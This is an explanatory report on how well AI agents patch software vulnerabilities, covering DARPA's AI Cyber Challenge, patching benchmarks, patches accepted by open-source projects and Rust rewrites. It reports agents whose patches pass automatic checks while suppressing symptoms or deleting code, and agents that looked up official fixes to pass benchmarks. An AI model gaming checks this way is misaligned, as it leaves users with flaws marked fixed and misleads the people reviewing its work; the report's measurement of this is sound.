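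Agents tend to edit code at the crash site because the sanitizer's report identifies that location. In 92 of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark, the developers' fix was outside the functions named in the report. In 64% of those cases, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol still edited a function named in the report.

Deleting code also stops attacks. One system prevented an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by removing the whole block that extracted details of encrypted connections.

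### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

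DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be writing a patch, proving that a flaw exists, judging somebody else's report, or matching a patch to a flaw, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is too high for a single system because it includes the cost of searching for flaws and of seven teams repeating each other's work.

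In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the teams' code and the competition records. About 84% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct. Less than a third of the patches from each of two other teams were correct, mainly because those teams submitted bursts of bad patches for a few programs. Much of the difference in final scores was unrelated to AI. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably disabled the systems that finished second and third.

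Seven of the Java flaws remained unpatched. Four of them were infinite loops, which leave much less evidence than a crash does. This is a serious limit because many flaws, such as the missing password check in the audit of vibe-coded applications, never cause a crash.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, running a model from early 2025. It produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts found that 20 of those patches were wrong. Running the model cost about $120. The expert review took one person a week, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw, so it already cost far more than the model.

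### Results from 2026

Members of Team Atlanta repeated this test in February 2026 with ten combinations of agent and model. Their *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 a year earlier. About 80% of the patches that passed their automatic checks were right, up from 62%. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand and found 145 patches that passed every check but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, 38 suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

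Manual review is slow, so other researchers have looked for stricter automatic checks. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used the tests that each project's developers added when they fixed the bug. For example, PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One possible patch rejects many mixtures of types. The developers' patch still accepts `range(9.9, '0')`, because PHP is meant to convert the text to a number. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the older tests, but only the developers' patch passes the test they added.

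*PatchBench* tests each patch against generated variations of the original attack, and the patch has to stop all of them. The patched program also has to produce the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a known good repair.

| Test | Patches that passed the basic check | Correct repairs | Who or what judged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, 63 planted flaws | About 89% | About 71% | Human reviewers |
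| Le and colleagues, 112 old bugs | 90.2% | 60.7% | Tests written by the developers |
| *PatchBench*, 213 old flaws | 97.2% | 59.2% | Attack variations, output comparison and project tests |

(The figures are for the best agents. The basic check is that the original attack fails, except in the first row, where it includes the project's tests and the percentage is calculated from the team's other results.)

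*PatchBench* includes only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Such flaws made up less than a third of the older benchmark, so the percentages in the third column don't estimate how often AI can repair an ordinary flaw. A developer's test can also fail a safe patch that made a different reasonable choice. *PatchBench* has some protection against this. The researchers inspected all 18 of one agent's patches that had failed only the output comparison, and found that every one was a bad repair.

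Other problems make AI look better at patching than it is. A model may have seen the published repairs for old flaws in training. About a quarter of agents' patches on the older benchmark closely resembled the developers' own, so *PatchBench* moves each flaw into a newer version of the program and rewrites the code around it. Le and colleagues saw one agent with web access look up the official repair and another find the answer in the project's change history, which agents can't do for a newly discovered flaw that has no repair yet.

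The models are improving at this, though more slowly than the basic check suggests. Over three generations of Claude, the share of bugs repaired to the developers' standard rose from 44% to 61%. Among patches that stopped the attack, the share that failed the developers' test fell from 44% to 33%. Newer models are now available and may do better. Spending more on the same model hardly helps, as raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best *PatchBench* score by about two points.

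A much worse result comes from 1Password, which makes password managers. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports that only 26.0% of 6,080 AI-written patches resolved the flaw without side effects. The test covered just six flaws, all with complicated repairs, and some of the prompts contained inaccurate information. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the two models tested also graded the patches and missed most of the defects. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to assume that the patches were better, because graders that miss defects make patches look better than they are unless they also reject many sound ones.

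### What this would save

The benchmark rates allow a rough estimate of staff time, assuming that reviewing a patch takes 45 minutes, repairing a flaw by hand takes five hours, and reviewers recognise every wrong patch. At Team Atlanta's best rates, engineers given 63 flaws to fix would spend 42 hours reviewing about 56 patches and 90 hours repairing the 18 flaws that still lacked a correct patch. That averages 2.1 hours per flaw instead of five, so the five engineers could make about 240 fixes a month instead of 100. At the *PatchBench* rates, they could make about 180.

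Either figure would cover the 160 findings the company gets after its code output doubles. Automated repair can be very useful without being very reliable. Most of the remaining time goes on flaws the AI patched incorrectly or could not patch, so better patches would save more time than faster reviews.

The assumption that reviewers catch every wrong patch is weak, because the experiments on supervision give little reason to expect it. If reviewers caught half of the wrong patches, the company would still ship about six for every 63 flaws. It would also take the badly patched flaws off its list, which can be worse than leaving them there.

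A second model can help select a patch before a person reviews it. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from several agents, its choices were usually as good as or better than those of the best single agent. Three candidate patches were enough to get this result. Wrong patches may be easier to identify when they can be compared with correct ones.

### Patches that projects have accepted

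Major open-source projects have accepted AI-written patches from Google, OpenAI and the security company AISLE. None of the three companies has published a true acceptance rate, which would have to include the patches that maintainers rejected.

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that open-source projects had accepted 72 fixes from CodeMender, Google's repair agent, by October 2025, six months into its development. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Since July 2026, Google has also attached CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. These reports suit automated repair well because each includes an input that reproduces the problem. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google's engineers still review each proposed patch, as a temporary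 measure, and that the service sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

AISLE found 20 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published in three security releases up to April 2026. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL used AISLE's patches for ten of them, unchanged or with small adjustments. Fort works for AISLE, which sells the AI system. But OpenSSL's own advisories name who developed each fix, and its reviewers are strict, so this is good evidence that AI can write patches fit for demanding software. It is weaker evidence of how often AI does so, because the article doesn't mention how many patches AISLE offered for the other ten flaws.

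The most detailed numbers come from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. An engineer from the firm spends a week on each project, using OpenAI's models to find bugs and write fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 accepted patches in June, some of which added tests or tools. A later tally, in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, covers 72 codebases:

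| | Number | Share of issues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Patch still open | 207 | 10% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |

Projects had accepted 70% of the patches written. The accepted and open patches add up to exactly 679, so either no patches were rejected or the tally omits those that were. The 23% is about twice the share that Anthropic could confirm for Glasswing, but these maintainers had applied for help and many of the issues are ordinary bugs.

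If each project got one 40-hour week, the engineers spent about six hours per accepted patch. That is fairly good, since it includes finding and sorting all 2,055 issues, but it is far from repair without people. Although the programme's purpose is to supply patches, two-thirds of the issues still had none.

In quotations that Trail of Bits chose for the same page, delighted maintainers praise the engineers at least as much as the models. One wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks", and another was glad to hand the sorting and patching to an experienced reviewer of cryptography.

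Anthropic's commercial scanner, Claude Security, suggests a fix with each finding, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that a person must approve each fix before deployment. Anthropic's count of the flaws customers patched this spring doesn't show how many suggested fixes they refused or rewrote, so we can't tell how good the suggestions were.

### Repairing code as AI writes it

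Fixing AI-written code before anyone uses it would be cheaper than fixing it later. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested this approach in August with four Claude models, which wrote Python programs for 26 tasks with known security pitfalls. Two scanners and a reviewing model checked each program. The model that wrote the program then tried to repair it, and the scanners checked the repaired version.

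When the writing model received only the reviewing model's comments and some background on the type of flaw, scanner findings fell by 42%. When it also received the scanners' findings, the drop was 57%. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new kind of finding, depending on the model and the method. Even in the best case, a quarter of the programs still had at least one finding.

At face value, either method would be enough for the company whose findings had doubled to 160 a month. It could fix 100, and would get 93 with the first method and 69 with the second. But the 57% reduction is inflated, because the model saw findings from the same scanners used to grade it. Surikov also didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, and deleting a feature can remove the findings in it. Flaws that scanners seldom detect, such as a missing access check, would mostly go unnoticed before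 and after the repair.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

AI can change a program so that a whole type of flaw stops being dangerous, instead of repairing flaws one at a time. Google used CodeMender to add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. The annotations specify the length of each block of memory, and the compiler adds checks that stop the program from accessing memory past the end of a block. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit.

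A more drastic method is to rewrite the program in a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Teams used to discuss large rewrites for years without doing them. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

Nobody can have read all of the new code in that time. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, one person would have had to read 2,000 lines an hour, day and night. At a more realistic 400 lines an hour, a full review would take about 33 working weeks. This matters less for memory safety, because the compiler checks every line outside sections that the programmer marks as unsafe. Rust does not prevent other flaws, such as SQL injection or a forgotten password check. For these, the project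 has to rely on its tests to show that half a million lines of new AI-written code still behave as the original did.

Still, rewriting old C and C++ software in a memory-safe language could prevent many vulnerabilities, since memory-safety mistakes once caused many of Microsoft's CVE records. Rewriting also removes insecure examples that coding agents would otherwise copy. Adding annotations is a more modest change, since it leaves the program's logic alone and gives reviewers far less to read.

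### Where repairs still wait for people

In many cases, AI has cut the time it takes to find a flaw's cause, write a patch and run the first tests from days to minutes. Choosing the right repair is often a different kind of problem. One flaw in Team Atlanta's test was a variant of a famous one in Log4j, a Java logging library, which could look up data from addresses that an attacker supplied. Many agents limited the feature to a list of approved protocols, but the reviewers thought it should be switched off entirely. Switching it off breaks any software that relies on it, so somebody has to decide whether keeping that software working justifies the risk of leaving the feature partly on.

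Compatibility testing is also hard to automate. The best check in *PatchBench* compares the patched program with one that already has a good repair, and no such program exists for a new flaw. A company can instead compare the patched version with the flawed one, but then it has to work out which differences are intended and which are damage.

Releases follow their own timetable. AISLE reported one of its OpenSSL flaws on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix that OpenSSL used, but the release came out on 7 April, 91 days later. OpenSSL considered the flaw minor, so it had little reason to hurry. (The US vulnerability database rated the same flaw 9.1 out of ten.)

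A patch protects users only after it is installed. The company in the earlier example could install 60 fixes a month, so it would remove only 60 flaws a month even if patches were free and perfect. Automated repair therefore helps most with online services, where the company that writes the patch can also install it the same day. It helps much less with routers and blogs that nobody maintains.
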